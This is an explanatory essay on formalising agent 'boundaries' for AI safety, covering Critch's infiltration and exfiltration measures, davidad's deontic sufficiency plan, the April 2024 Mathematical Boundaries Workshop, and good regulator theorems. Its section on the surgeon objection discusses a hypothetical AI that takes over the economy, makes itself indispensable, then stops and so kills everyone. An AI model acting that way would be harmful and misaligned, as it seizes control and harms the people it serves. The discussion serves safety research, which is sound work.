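# Chris Lakin's Mathematical Boundaries Workshop and what it produced

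## The idea of boundaries and Lakin's 2023 compilation

In April 2024 Chris Lakin, Evan Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri brought category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together, and artificial-life researchers to Berkeley for the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop. They wanted to define mathematically an idea that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had put forward in 2022. Living things keep an inside separate from an outside. Critch calls this separation a boundary, though Lakin often says "membrane" to avoid the everyday sense of "boundary". If someone could define the separation precisely, without first working out what each living thing wants, then preserving it might be a good part of keeping humans safe from AI.

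Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) gives as examples a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. By a boundary, he means a layer of some kind that separates a living system from its surroundings and whose existence doesn't depend entirely on that system's opinion, not just "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". Norms can protect such a layer. For example, an employee who asks before hugging the boss is following a protocol for crossing the boss's personal space. But many norms don't protect boundaries. *Acausal normalcy* (2023) contrasts "get my consent before entering my home", which concerns a boundary, with a rule that everyone should copy the season's fashions, which doesn't.

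Critch came to the subject through bargaining theory. A utility function in the standard sense has no natural zero, because one can shift or stretch it without changing any of the choices it describes. Bargaining solutions such as John Nash's need a zero, so they start from a "disagreement point", the payoffs that the parties fall back on if talks fail, and treat it as a constant. In practice it often changes, since a party who dislikes what you said during the talks can retaliate afterwards. Critch proposes that boundaries keep the point fixed. If two people can each go home and shut the door, they have a fallback that the theory can start from.

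### The definition

Critch wrote down the mathematics in October 2022, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of complete world states in which each depends only on the one before, and he divides every state into four parts:

- the viscera (V), the interior of the system;
- the active boundary (A), those features of the surface that mainly the interior controls, which one can read as actions;
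- the passive boundary (P), those features of the surface that mainly the environment controls, which one can read as perceptions;
- the environment (E), which is everything else.

Very roughly, a person's V is their thoughts and organs, A is their speech and moving limbs, and P is their retinas and eardrums. The parts need not be tidy regions of space, but they must not overlap or leave anything out.

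A perfect boundary forbids four direct influences from one time step to the next: the outside (E) may not act on the interior (V) or the active boundary (A), and the interior may not act on the outside or the passive boundary (P). Outside influence must therefore reach the passive boundary before the interior, and the interior can affect the outside only through the active boundary. In statistics, a set of variables that carries all the influence between an inside and an outside is called a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has separate channels for outward and inward influence.

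He measures the leaks with two quantities, infiltration and exfiltration:

Infil = Aggₜ I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil = Aggₜ I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z. Agg is a way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration therefore measures how much learning the environment's current state reduces your uncertainty about the interior and its actions a moment later, when you already know the current state of the interior and the whole surface.

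Critch's quantity has the same form as transfer entropy, an established measure of information flow. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) defines transfer entropy from a system U to a system V as I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Uₜ | Vₜ). Critch's formula also conditions on the passive boundary, so ordinary perception adds nothing to the quantity.

For example, suppose someone flips a fair coin outside an agent, and at the next step some part of the agent's interior matches the result, although nothing on its surface registered it. The flip had 1 bit of uncertainty and the interior removes all of it, so infiltration at that step is 1 bit. If the interior matches the result only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so infiltration is about 0.53 bits. If it matches half the time, it gives no information about the flip, and infiltration is zero.

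If the agent instead looks at the coin, the result is already on the retina when the interior takes it in. Knowing P is then enough to know the result, so E adds no further information and infiltration is zero, even though the interior ends up with the same information as before.

The coin also shows a limitation of the formula as a safety measure, because the formula measures information, which is a poor proxy for damage. A coin with two heads carries no uncertainty, so an interior fully exposed to it still scores zero. A lethal event that occurs at one step in a thousand contributes only about 0.011 bits per step. If you average over a long history, a single breach also adds almost nothing to the score, whereas taking the maximum would preserve it. The score depends on which histories you consider likely and on how you aggregate, and Critch leaves both choices open.

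His definition also requires that a living system's interior and boundary together implement a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going. Formally, a decision rule takes in V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because E is not an input, the rule can describe the system perfectly only when infiltration is zero. The system survives as a decision-maker for as long as the rule describes it reasonably well.

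This lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. For example, two paramecia may open their membranes to exchange DNA. If one opens in a way that leaves the other's decision rule working, and the other uses that rule to choose to open too, neither has violated the other's boundary. Critch conjectures that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge in colonies of quite arbitrary living systems. He calls this "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here", and did not prove one. A reader who later reviewed *Acausal normalcy* found the role of boundaries in it somewhat plausible, but complained that Critch had so far produced "little in the way of compelling mathematical models" to support them.

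### What Lakin gathered

Lakin published the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* in May 2023 and kept adding to it until January 2024. It lists every post he could find that connected boundaries with AI safety. A late update announces an upcoming workshop, but the compilation contains no results from the workshops of February and April 2024.

Lakin's 2023 compilation takes from Critch, among much else, the claim that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. Lakin put the point more simply in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), arguing that you can respect a bacterium's boundary by leaving its membrane alone, without any theory of what the bacterium prefers.

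Scott Garrabrant's entry is the most mathematical after Critch's. Garrabrant had earlier developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing a world as the joint product of an agent's choices and its environment's. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) he separates two ways of cutting an agent out of the world. One can sort the objects: these atoms are inside, those are outside. Or one can factor the state space, writing each possible state of the world as a pair, one state for the agent and one for the environment. Garrabrant usually prefers factoring, because it does not presuppose a list of objects. A meme or an algorithm has no skin, and he expects such "informational organisms" to matter more and more. Take the physical objects away, he argues, and what a boundary maintains is independence. Keeping the inside's information in is privacy, and keeping the outside from controlling the inside is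 free will. (These line up neatly with low exfiltration and low infiltration.)

Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute comes from computer security. His object-capability model lets a process access a resource only if it has permission. Lakin applies this to people, saying that only you can observe your own experience, which is like a read privilege, and only you can control your own actions, which is like a write privilege. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, mostly asks questions, including whether boundaries appear by default in complex systems or only under pressure from selection or training, why biology is so modular, and what mathematical language is right for these ideas.

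The compilation's main contribution is to put these ideas side by side. People working on bargaining, the foundations of agency and secure software all use something similar, which suggests they may be describing the same thing, but Lakin does not show that they are. A directed Markov blanket, a factorisation of state space and a table of access permissions are different kinds of mathematical object, and the compilation provides neither a translation between them nor a procedure for finding the boundaries in a given world. One commenter pointed to work by Dalton Sakthivadivel showing that sparse couplings, which the commenter equates with boundaries, are ubiquitous in high-dimensional systems. That eases the worry that boundaries might not exist, but if they are everywhere, it is harder to say which of them an AI should protect.

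### Why davidad wanted boundaries

Lakin features David Dalrymple (davidad) most prominently because he had a specific use for the concept. In December 2022, davidad sketched a plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. (He marked the draft as largely outdated in March 2024, by which time a government-funded programme had replaced it.) Under the plan, people and AI services would build an explicit model of the world and state in the model's own language what they want and what must not happen. An algorithm would then check each proposed policy against the model before anyone deployed it. An algorithm can only check what someone has written down formally, so the plan needs a formal statement of safety.

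His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that such a statement exists. More precisely, there is some set of features of possible futures that humans can understand and that can feasibly be kept near zero, and keeping all of them there makes existential safety highly probable. "Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions, so the features are a list of things not to do. "Sufficiency" means enough for survival, but not necessarily for a good life. Lakin argued in *Safety First* (2024) that safety only requires that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, which is hopefully easier to secure than full alignment.

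Boundaries were davidad's main reason for optimism. In a comment that Lakin quotes, he calls defending the boundaries of sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. When Lakin wrote up the proposal in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023), davidad replied that it painted a fine picture of his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency". Lakin's compilation also excerpts an explanation of davidad's plan by two other writers, who note that such a system could protect people from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside a person's Markov blanket.

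In February 2024, when one workshop was about to start and the April one was being planned, Lakin asked davidad what he was after. In the resulting dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He took this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. The connection between a protected boundary and the first two injunctions is fairly easy to see. For cooperation, davidad suggests using boundaries to pick out the humans in a world model and then defining a game in which they count as players, even if the AI predicts them so well that it would more naturally treat them as part of the environment. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this direction.

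These aims are moral, or perhaps regulatory, and they differ from those of the two people whose mathematics davidad was borrowing. Critch wants to know how agents come to deal with one another peacefully, and Lakin reads him as looking for a protocol that makes cooperation safe for whoever follows it. Lakin understands Garrabrant to care about boundaries in the world at large, as things that keep causes local and the future predictable. A boundary that matters to Garrabrant's theory does not have to surround anyone davidad wants to protect.

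They also disagree about time. Critch's formulas compare the whole world at step t with the whole world at step t+1, which assumes a single global clock. He knew that this ignores relativity and did not think it spoiled the concept. But the coin example shows that the assumption causes problems even without relativity. Suppose the coin lands at step 1, reaches the retina at step 2 and reaches the interior at step 3. Infiltration is zero, as it should be. Recording the same history only at every other step, starting with step 1, leaves out the retina's response at step 2. The interior at step 3 then depends on the coin at step 1 in a way that the agent's state at step 1 doesn't account for, so the formula gives 1 bit of infiltration even though the agent only looked at the coin.

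In the dialogue, davidad calls the global clock "clearly inadequate". He would prefer a partial order, which puts two events in order only if one came causally before the other. Garrabrant would remove time from the foundations entirely, and davidad thinks that perspective is even better, though harder to build on.

Garrabrant's second complaint, in the comments on *Part 3a*, was that some features of a surface seem to belong to both the active and the passive side, or to neither. Critch answered that one could assign each feature by its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, here between interior and environment. Garrabrant found this interesting but "a little too approximate" for his taste.

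### The surgeon and the AI that walks away

The sharpest objections in the compilation's comments come from a reader who accepts that mathematics can capture boundaries but doubts that any simple rule about them is a good one. The reader argues that surgeons are right to cut people open, and that most people would say killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right, though both acts cross a boundary. An AI could also take over the entire economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop, which would kill everyone without crossing anyone's boundary.

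Lakin's answer to the last case is that an AI that had promised to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing from them. That works if there was a promise. An AI that merely made itself indispensable has broken no agreement, and that case is more worrying.

davidad does not try to stretch the concept so far. In the comments on Lakin's 2024 post he offers a test for what counts as piercing a boundary: an act pierces it if, compared with what would otherwise have happened, it makes the four-part model of the person predict worse than a model that allows forbidden influences. He then runs through a reader's list of cases:

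- Ordinary speech probably passes, since it arrives through the senses in the usual way.
- Sealing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces, because the model of a typical human includes being able to walk out into the street.
- Withholding a cure definitely does not.
- Destroying all of a person's food sources "almost surely" does not either.

He concludes that an AI safety agenda would also have to specify some positive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a breathable atmosphere. This seems to me the right response to the economy case. It is also a real concession, because a list of prohibitions is no longer enough and somebody has to decide which positive goals to add.

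Lakin considers the case of Hitler and wonders whether the theory might need a rule to minimise net boundary violations. Lakin notes that such a rule comes close to utilitarianism and leaves the question open.

On the remaining example, the surgeon, Lakin replies that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but adds that consent does not always cancel a violation. This is sensible ethics, but the mathematics does not account for consent. Nothing in the formula for infiltration distinguishes surgery that the patient asked for from a stabbing. In the dialogue, davidad uses the same example and calls what is missing a boundary protocol, a procedure under which a crossing is legitimate. Without one, he says, a patient could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the surgeon's blade.

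Critch's paramecia example suggests a possible protocol, in which a crossing is legitimate if the other party's decision rule keeps working and leads it to open the boundary. But a reader of Lakin's 2024 post pointed out that viruses generally get into a cell because the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The reader could not distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary. Advertising raises the same difficulty for people. Davidad's test may well allow an advert that influences someone through the normal channels, which he calls "a weak point" of the concept. One remedy he suggests is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans.

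He thought Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries. He could not see how to fill in the mathematical details and hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from other workshop participants, could write some indications of how to do it.

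## The April 2024 workshop and its search for a shared mathematical language

Critch and davidad had a chance to discuss boundary protocols in person at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop on 10–12 February 2024. Lakin's list of thirteen attendees also includes Garrabrant, all three organisers of the April workshop, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which helped fund the February workshop.

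Lakin (2023) had planned the February workshop around "chefs" and "cooks". The chefs, people such as Critch who had thought about boundaries for a long time, would choose research directions and suggest empirical projects, and the cooks would have the time to carry them out. Lakin wanted money ready so nobody had to wait for a funder after the workshop, and suggested $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for a month. Austin Chen, a friend of Lakin's, gave $1,000 and called the idea interesting but "very early stage".

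By 13 January the plan had changed. The people Lakin had invited all seemed to have research funding already, and davidad had asked him to plan a second, larger workshop. It would run for five days in April at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Lakin sought up to $93,392 for it, though he thought $75,000 more likely. On 9 February he announced a $40,000 grant from ACX Grants, the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme. He had applied for a seed fund, but the grant also covered workshops. Lakin later reported that he had spent it on the April workshop and given what was left to individual researchers.

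Participants in the February workshop had explored what one might want to do with boundaries, and in April the organisers wanted participants to make mathematical design decisions that would produce a model specific enough to be useful. (Miyazono, who wrote most of the organisers' retrospective, remarked that the natural next question is "useful for what".) They therefore invited people with more mathematical training who were inclined to formalise things. Fewer people came to both workshops than the organisers had intended, mainly because of availability, so most of the people choosing the mathematics in April had missed the February discussions about its purpose.

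### Thursday to Sunday

Lakin had announced five days, but by Miyazono's count the workshop lasted four, from a Thursday to a Sunday. Each day was supposed to have a talk and a breakout session before lunch, then another breakout and a longer discussion. The group dropped this plan after about one morning. People wanted to keep discussing Thursday's talk, by the artificial-life researcher Martin Biehl, so the breakouts moved to the afternoon. One group tried to specify things by the wholes they take part in, whereas category theorists more often build wholes out of parts. Another group discussed gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a simple computer simulation.

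On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, the study of how systems keep something in a desired state. The group found it so engaging that they agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. That afternoon some participants tried to choose formal definitions for the words Virgo had used, while others tried to generalise a classic law about regulators. The organisers had learned in February that people need a large block of time to write things up, so they set aside most of Saturday for it. On Sunday people began to leave, a few visitors arrived, and the conversation drifted from topic to topic.

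Miyazono's account of these days accounts for four write-ups:

- Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory, wrote about the attempt to define Virgo's terms.
- Biehl wrote about generalising the law of requisite variety, the classic law about regulators.
- Biehl also wrote an earlier piece, which is almost certainly the one on gliders.
- Someone whom Miyazono calls only Kevin, probably the category theorist Kevin Carlson, wrote about nondeterminism after a small Saturday session on it.

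Miyazono published the links before reading any of the write-ups and warned readers not to expect answers to questions about them. So the organisers' retrospective is good evidence of what people worked on, but not of whether the mathematics succeeded.

### Agreeing on the word "system"

Libkind's account appeared on 25 April 2024, according to the *Archive Index* of LocalCharts, a forum for category theorists. In the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, Libkind describes how a small group went back through Virgo's talk and wrote down every key word and symbol. They wanted to separate the ideas Virgo cared about from the notation he happened to choose.

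One item on the list was the formula h: E × A → E × A. Virgo meant E and A as sets, E × A as the set of all pairs with one member from each, and h as an ordinary function from pairs to pairs. His listeners had each been translating the formula into something else. Kevin was thinking in terms of fibrations, families of structures that vary over some base. Another participant was thinking in terms of polynomial functors, which can describe interfaces where the inputs a system accepts depend on its current output. For example, you can push a door shut only while it is open.

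These choices affect what one can prove, and nobody had stated theirs. Libkind calls the conversations "fraught and halting" because each one was secretly "a heated negotiation about ontology, aka what words mean". Libkind doesn't object to such negotiation, and thinks it is part of doing mathematics about things people care about. But at a workshop on boundaries, Libkind wanted to negotiate the meanings of "boundary" and "boundary violation", and the group was still negotiating those of "system" and "dynamics".

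The letter A means different things in the work of Critch, Biehl and Virgo, so a reader who moves between them can follow every line and still misunderstand. Critch uses it for the active boundary, which is part of the world's state. In Biehl's write-up on gliders, it stands for the possible signals a system sends out, which are not a separate part of the state. In Virgo's formula, A is one of the two things that h updates.

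### Four definitions and a thermostat

The group then proposed definitions based on the double categorical systems theory of the mathematician David Jaz Myers, which Libkind considers a natural way to talk about boundaries. The definitions use an operad, a collection of operations that each take several inputs and give one output, with rules for plugging the operations into one another:

- An interface is a type in the operad. Informally, it lists what can go into a system and what can come out.
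- A system is a particular thing that has a given interface.
- An interaction is an operation that takes several interfaces and gives a single new one. It is a wiring plan for any systems with the right interfaces.
- The composite is the result of applying the plan to actual systems. It is itself a system, so one can wire it into something larger.

If φ is the interaction and S₁, …, Sₙ are the systems, the composite is written Sys(φ)(S₁, …, Sₙ). Sys is the rule that supplies the available systems for each interface and connects them. The theory is "double" because it has a second kind of arrow for comparing systems, such as a simplified model and the detailed one it tracks.

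For example, a room takes in a heater signal, on or off, and gives out a temperature. A thermostat takes in a temperature and gives out a signal. At each step the room warms by one degree if the signal is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat's next signal is on if the temperature it reads is below 20 degrees, and off otherwise. The interaction is the plan that connects each one's output to the other's input. The composite is a heated room with no inputs left, so it is a closed system.

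If the room starts at 19 degrees with the signal off, the composite goes to 18 degrees with the signal on, then 19 on, 20 on, 21 off, 20 off, and back to 19 off. It repeats these six states forever.

The four definitions establish that this composite exists and that its thermostat could be replaced by another with the same interface, but they don't include temperatures, steps or loops. Libkind happily calls them "heretically synthetic", meaning that they specify how systems relate without specifying what a system is made of. For a more concrete approach, Libkind suggests fixing the interfaces as wiring diagrams whose wires have a direction, or using polynomial functors.

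Libkind also lists the ideas that the group still had to define before Virgo's talk would make sense:

- the state space, which the group wanted so that it could divide a system up in ways that ignore its dynamics, such as separating the states below 20 degrees from the rest;
- forward-closed sets, which are sets of states that a system never leaves once it is inside, such as the six states in the loop;
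- time, which one may need in order to say that something stays the same;
- a part of a system.

The four definitions supply most of what Critch's formula for infiltration requires: a state, a division of that state into parts, and a step from one moment to the next. They don't supply the probabilities that the formula also needs. The group had provisionally agreed on a starting point from which someone might reach Critch's definition, but had not found a new way of writing it.

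The theory also has difficulty describing violations of a boundary, because all interaction in it goes through interfaces. Suppose someone opens the thermostat's case and flips the switch inside with a finger. The thermostat's state changes without any temperature reading to account for it, which is what Critch means by infiltration. But the composite of room and thermostat contains no finger. A modeller can add an input for fingers, but then flipping the switch is an ordinary interaction rather than a violation. To describe it as a violation, the modeller would have to measure how the actual world differs from the composite it was supposed to be. (davidad's test for piercing a boundary, which compares how well two models of a person predict, does something like this.) The second kind of arrow might be a natural place to start, but the four definitions do not include such a comparison. Libkind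 and Myers developed the general approach further in a 2025 paper on a double operadic theory of systems.

Libkind's examples of boundaries show that the group would have had to clarify that word too. They include the walls of a home, the borders of a nation and the temperature set-point of a thermostat. Walls and borders separate an inside from an outside, while a set-point is a target that a system is meant to stay near. Miyazono left the workshop thinking that these two ideas should have different names. He suggested "membrane" for whatever separates an agent's body from its environment, even if it isn't made of matter, and "margin" or "viability regime" for the range of conditions in which the agent does well. The distinction matters for safety because an AI could leave every membrane intact while pushing people out of the conditions they need, as in the case of the AI that takes over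 the economy and then stops.

### A glider has no fixed boundary

Some things that plainly have boundaries do not fit a fixed division into system and environment. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* takes its main example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A simple rule updates every cell at every step according to its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders arise from the rule without being programmed into it, and they travel, collide and disappear.

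Biehl argues that glider-like patterns have unusually interesting boundaries, which move, are maintained by the pattern itself, and can form or break while the simulation runs. He thinks they matter to AI safety because they resemble organisms and AI systems, which exist only for a while and partly maintain themselves, through metabolism in organisms and error correction in computers. Organisms and AI systems may also move, grow and replicate. Each of these features appears in some glider-like pattern, though Biehl knows of none that has them all. These patterns are therefore the closest known analogue of organisms and machines in a system whose rules are completely known, and mathematicians who cannot define a glider's boundary are probably not ready to define a person's.

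The obvious approach is to split the Game of Life into two connected machines, one for the glider and one for everything else. Biehl uses Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current state. The environment has states E, receives the glider's actions A and sends out perceptions P. The glider has states V, receives P and sends out A. The thermostat and the room fit this pattern. The next step would be to show that the two machines, wired together, behave exactly like the original grid.

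Biehl gives two reasons why this fails. The division into two machines should appear and disappear with the glider, but a fixed division is always there. And even while a glider exists, no function can take a snapshot of the whole grid and return the state of that glider. A snapshot might show one glider near the top left and another further down the diagonal, in exactly the place and shape that the first will have seventeen steps later. The glider that travels along this path could then be the one at the top left, or an older one that has already reached the lower position. Following the glider through time would show which one is meant, but the function's only input is the snapshot.

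This is also a problem for Critch's definition, at least if the same rule divides every state of the world into four parts. A person is harder to confuse with an identical copy further down the road, but people move, grow, and replace the matter they are made of. Biehl's example suggests looking for a boundary in a history of the world rather than in a single state. He sees some promise in existing methods for changing how systems are wired together as they run, which might handle movement. Systems that appear, disappear, grow, or replicate would need further research.

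### Chance

The thermostat and the Game of Life are deterministic, so their present state determines the next one. Real boundaries are less predictable, and even a glider is unpredictable if you consider it alone, because you don't know what might hit it next. A probabilistic model gives each possible next state a probability, while a possibilistic model lists only which next states can occur. Thursday's glider group considered nondeterministic and possibilistic descriptions, and the small Saturday session returned to nondeterminism.

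Paul Wang later addressed the same mathematical problem in a paper he announced in *Nondeterministic behaviours in double categorical systems theory* (Wang 2025). He builds on Myers's framework, which is enough to explain the paper's resemblance to the workshop's interests, so the paper isn't evidence of what the workshop produced. It does show what a shared language would need to handle chance.

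A key requirement in *Nondeterministic Behaviours* (2025) is that a random history must record how states at different times depend on one another, as well as how likely each state is at each time. For example, a coin tossed once and left on a table and a coin tossed again at every step each have probability one half of showing heads at any given moment. But if the first coin shows heads now, it will certainly show heads at the next step, whereas the second may not. Infiltration relates one moment to the next, so it depends on the same kind of information. A theory that kept only the separate probabilities for each moment could not state Critch's formula.

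Wang uses Markov categories, an abstract setting for probability in which the arrows behave like random processes, and represents a nondeterministic system as a deterministic rule with an extra random input. Wang combines the histories of two parts into a history of the whole using conditional products, which join two random quantities that share a component by assuming they are independent once the shared component is known. A Markov blanket has the same form, with the surface as the shared component. The theory can also represent Knightian uncertainty, in which several outcomes are possible but their probabilities are unknown. That would be useful for protecting a person's boundary from such events.

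### Who should choose the definitions

The organisers had hoped davidad would attend, but he could not, and much of the moderating fell to Miyazono, who has a doctorate in applied physics and had recently founded Atlas Computing to work on davidad's Open Agency Architecture. He knew he lacked the background to contribute to the mathematics, but thought he could at least make proposals for others to improve. Other people turned out to be far better at spotting a starting point that the participants would accept. He said that believing he knew enough mathematics to moderate was probably his greatest act of hubris since founding Atlas Computing, and he thanked Baltieri and Brendan Fong, a category theorist at the Topos Institute, for taking over.

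The participants' different backgrounds made it harder to find a shared language. Miyazono estimated that about 40% of them would normally attend only conferences on applied category theory, another 40% only conferences on artificial life, and the remaining 20% interdisciplinary events like this one. He thought this mix made the conversations particularly interesting, but it also meant that participants arrived with few definitions in common. Libkind's account suggests that a shared field would not have been enough, since even people who thought in terms of category theory were using different parts of it.

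An earlier workshop had brought together similar groups with more success. *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) describes a Topos Institute event for 24 researchers, mostly from applied category theory and AI safety. Its first lesson is to "ask the experts", and its example is Duncan Sabien, who moderated and directed the workshop. That lesson is only partly useful for the April 2024 workshop, because a skilled moderator can notice that two people are using "system" differently but may not know which definition will still work two days later.

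Libkind advises the organisers of any further workshop to choose carefully, beforehand, which basic terms to fix and what they will mean. Participants should then keep to those choices unless they have a proof that the choices have to change, "or at least slightly more than just a vibe". This would have saved much of Friday afternoon. But it would be hard for the organisers, who would need to know the mathematics well enough to choose, and to explain double operads to the artificial-life researchers in the room. They might also choose badly. If they had committed in advance to a fixed division between each system and its environment, Biehl's two gliders would have proved that the choice had to change.

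## Regulators and models: the line of work around Virgo's talk

Libkind wrote for the Topos Institute that Virgo's Friday talk was about the good regulator theorem. A regulator is a system that keeps itself or its surroundings within a chosen set of acceptable states, as a thermostat does for a room. The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. In August 2025, sixteen months after the workshop, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and the independent researcher Matteo Capucci published a different theorem with a similar slogan.

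### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that modelling a system is necessary for regulating it well, not optional. Someone designing a regulator for airport traffic could then start by modelling the traffic, knowing the effort wouldn't be wasted. Neuroscientists would know that a brain must model its surroundings if it regulates well and efficiently.

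In their set-up, a system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator responds to each state. The state and response together determine an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird and the gun belong to the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the good outcomes are hits. For the theorem, they count regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, its unpredictability in bits, is as low as possible.

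A regulator is not optimal if it varies its response to the same state and the different responses lead to different outcomes, because shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy. For example, suppose a system has two equally likely states. In the first, the regulator always brings about outcome 1. In the second, it brings about outcome 1 half the time and outcome 2 half the time. Outcome 1 then has probability 3/4, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to outcome 1, the entropy would be zero.

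An optimal regulator can vary its response to a state if the responses all lead to the same outcome. This variation doesn't improve the outcome, so one can keep a single response for each state. This gives a function h from the system's states to the regulator's responses. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

This is much weaker than the title implies. The proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby concede that others may do just as well while being "unnecessarily complex". A more serious problem is that h can be any function. If one response suits every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model of the system, though its behaviour carries no information about the system. The entropy measure is also odd, because if the only outcomes are hit and miss,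 a hunter who always misses has an entropy of zero and is a perfect regulator.

The proof shows that at least one of the best regulators responds to the system's state without randomising. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) notes that critics have found the definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose and have doubted that the proof supports its main claim. The proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes one restriction by letting chance affect the outcome even when the system's state and the regulator's response are fixed.

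### Six disturbances and two responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, is a relative of the good regulator theorem and easier to defend. It limits how much a regulator can achieve with few responses. In this table, six disturbances can occur, the regulator has two responses, and the numbers are outcomes:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
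| Response 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. The regulator does best by answering a, b and c with response 1 and the rest with response 2, which leaves outcomes 1, 2 and 3. With six disturbances and two responses, no table with this property allows fewer than three outcomes, because at least three disturbances must get the same response, and those three have different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To guarantee a single outcome here, the regulator would need six responses.

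The law depends on different disturbances leading to different outcomes when the response is the same, and in nature this often fails. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment even though it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements. Many different disturbances lead to the same outcome if the bacterium keeps moving until it is somewhere better.

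Biehl's second write-up from the workshop came out of an attempt to generalise this law. The count above covers a single round, with one disturbance and one response. An organism goes through many rounds, and what it does in one changes what it meets in the next, so a version of the law for organisms would have to allow for that. The theorem that Virgo and Biehl later published covers repeated rounds, though it is about models rather than the number of responses. Like the law, it considers only what can and cannot happen, not how probable it is.

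### The theorem of August 2025

Artificial-life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything, which seems to conflict with Conant and Ashby's slogan. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the October 2025 Artificial Life conference, keeps the slogan by changing what it means to have a model.

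They begin with two coupled machines, an agent and an environment. The agent has a set of states X, a function r that gives its action in each state, and a function u that gives its next state from its current state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set of states Y and a function e that takes a state and an action and returns a new state and a reading. At each time step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent updates its state. The pair (x, y) of agent state and environment state describes the state of the whole system.

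An observer then chooses a good set G, the pairs that count as acceptable. G may restrict only the environment, as when a thermostat regulates a room, or only the agent, as when an animal regulates its own temperature. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning the system never leaves R once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

Take a room whose temperature runs from 1 to 4. Within that range, the temperature rises by one when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The heater switches on after a reading of 2 or less and off after 3 or more. The good set is every pair in which the temperature is 2 or 3.

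From (on, 2), the room warms to 3. The heater reads 3 and switches off, giving (off, 3). The room then cools to 2, and the heater reads 2 and switches on, returning to (on, 2). The set {(on, 2), (off, 3)} is therefore a regulating set, and the heater is a good regulator.

Starting from (on, 3) fails. The temperature is acceptable at first, but the heater is still on, so the room warms to 4, which is outside the good set. The heater then switches off and the system joins the loop at (off, 3). Starting from (off, 2) fails in the same way at the cold end.

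The order of events matters. If the heater and the room updated simultaneously, like the thermostat and room described earlier, the temperature would cycle through 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. There would be no regulating set, and the same heater would not be a good regulator.

#### Reading beliefs into a heater

For each agent state x, Virgo and colleagues collect the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set:

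ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

They call ψ a belief map. In the example, ψ(on) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}, so an observer can interpret the heater in state "on" as believing that the temperature is 2.

To deserve the name, beliefs should change sensibly as evidence arrives. Suppose you know that the environment is in some set of states B. You take action a and get reading s. You can then work out which states the environment might now be in:

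update(B, a, s) = { y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B }

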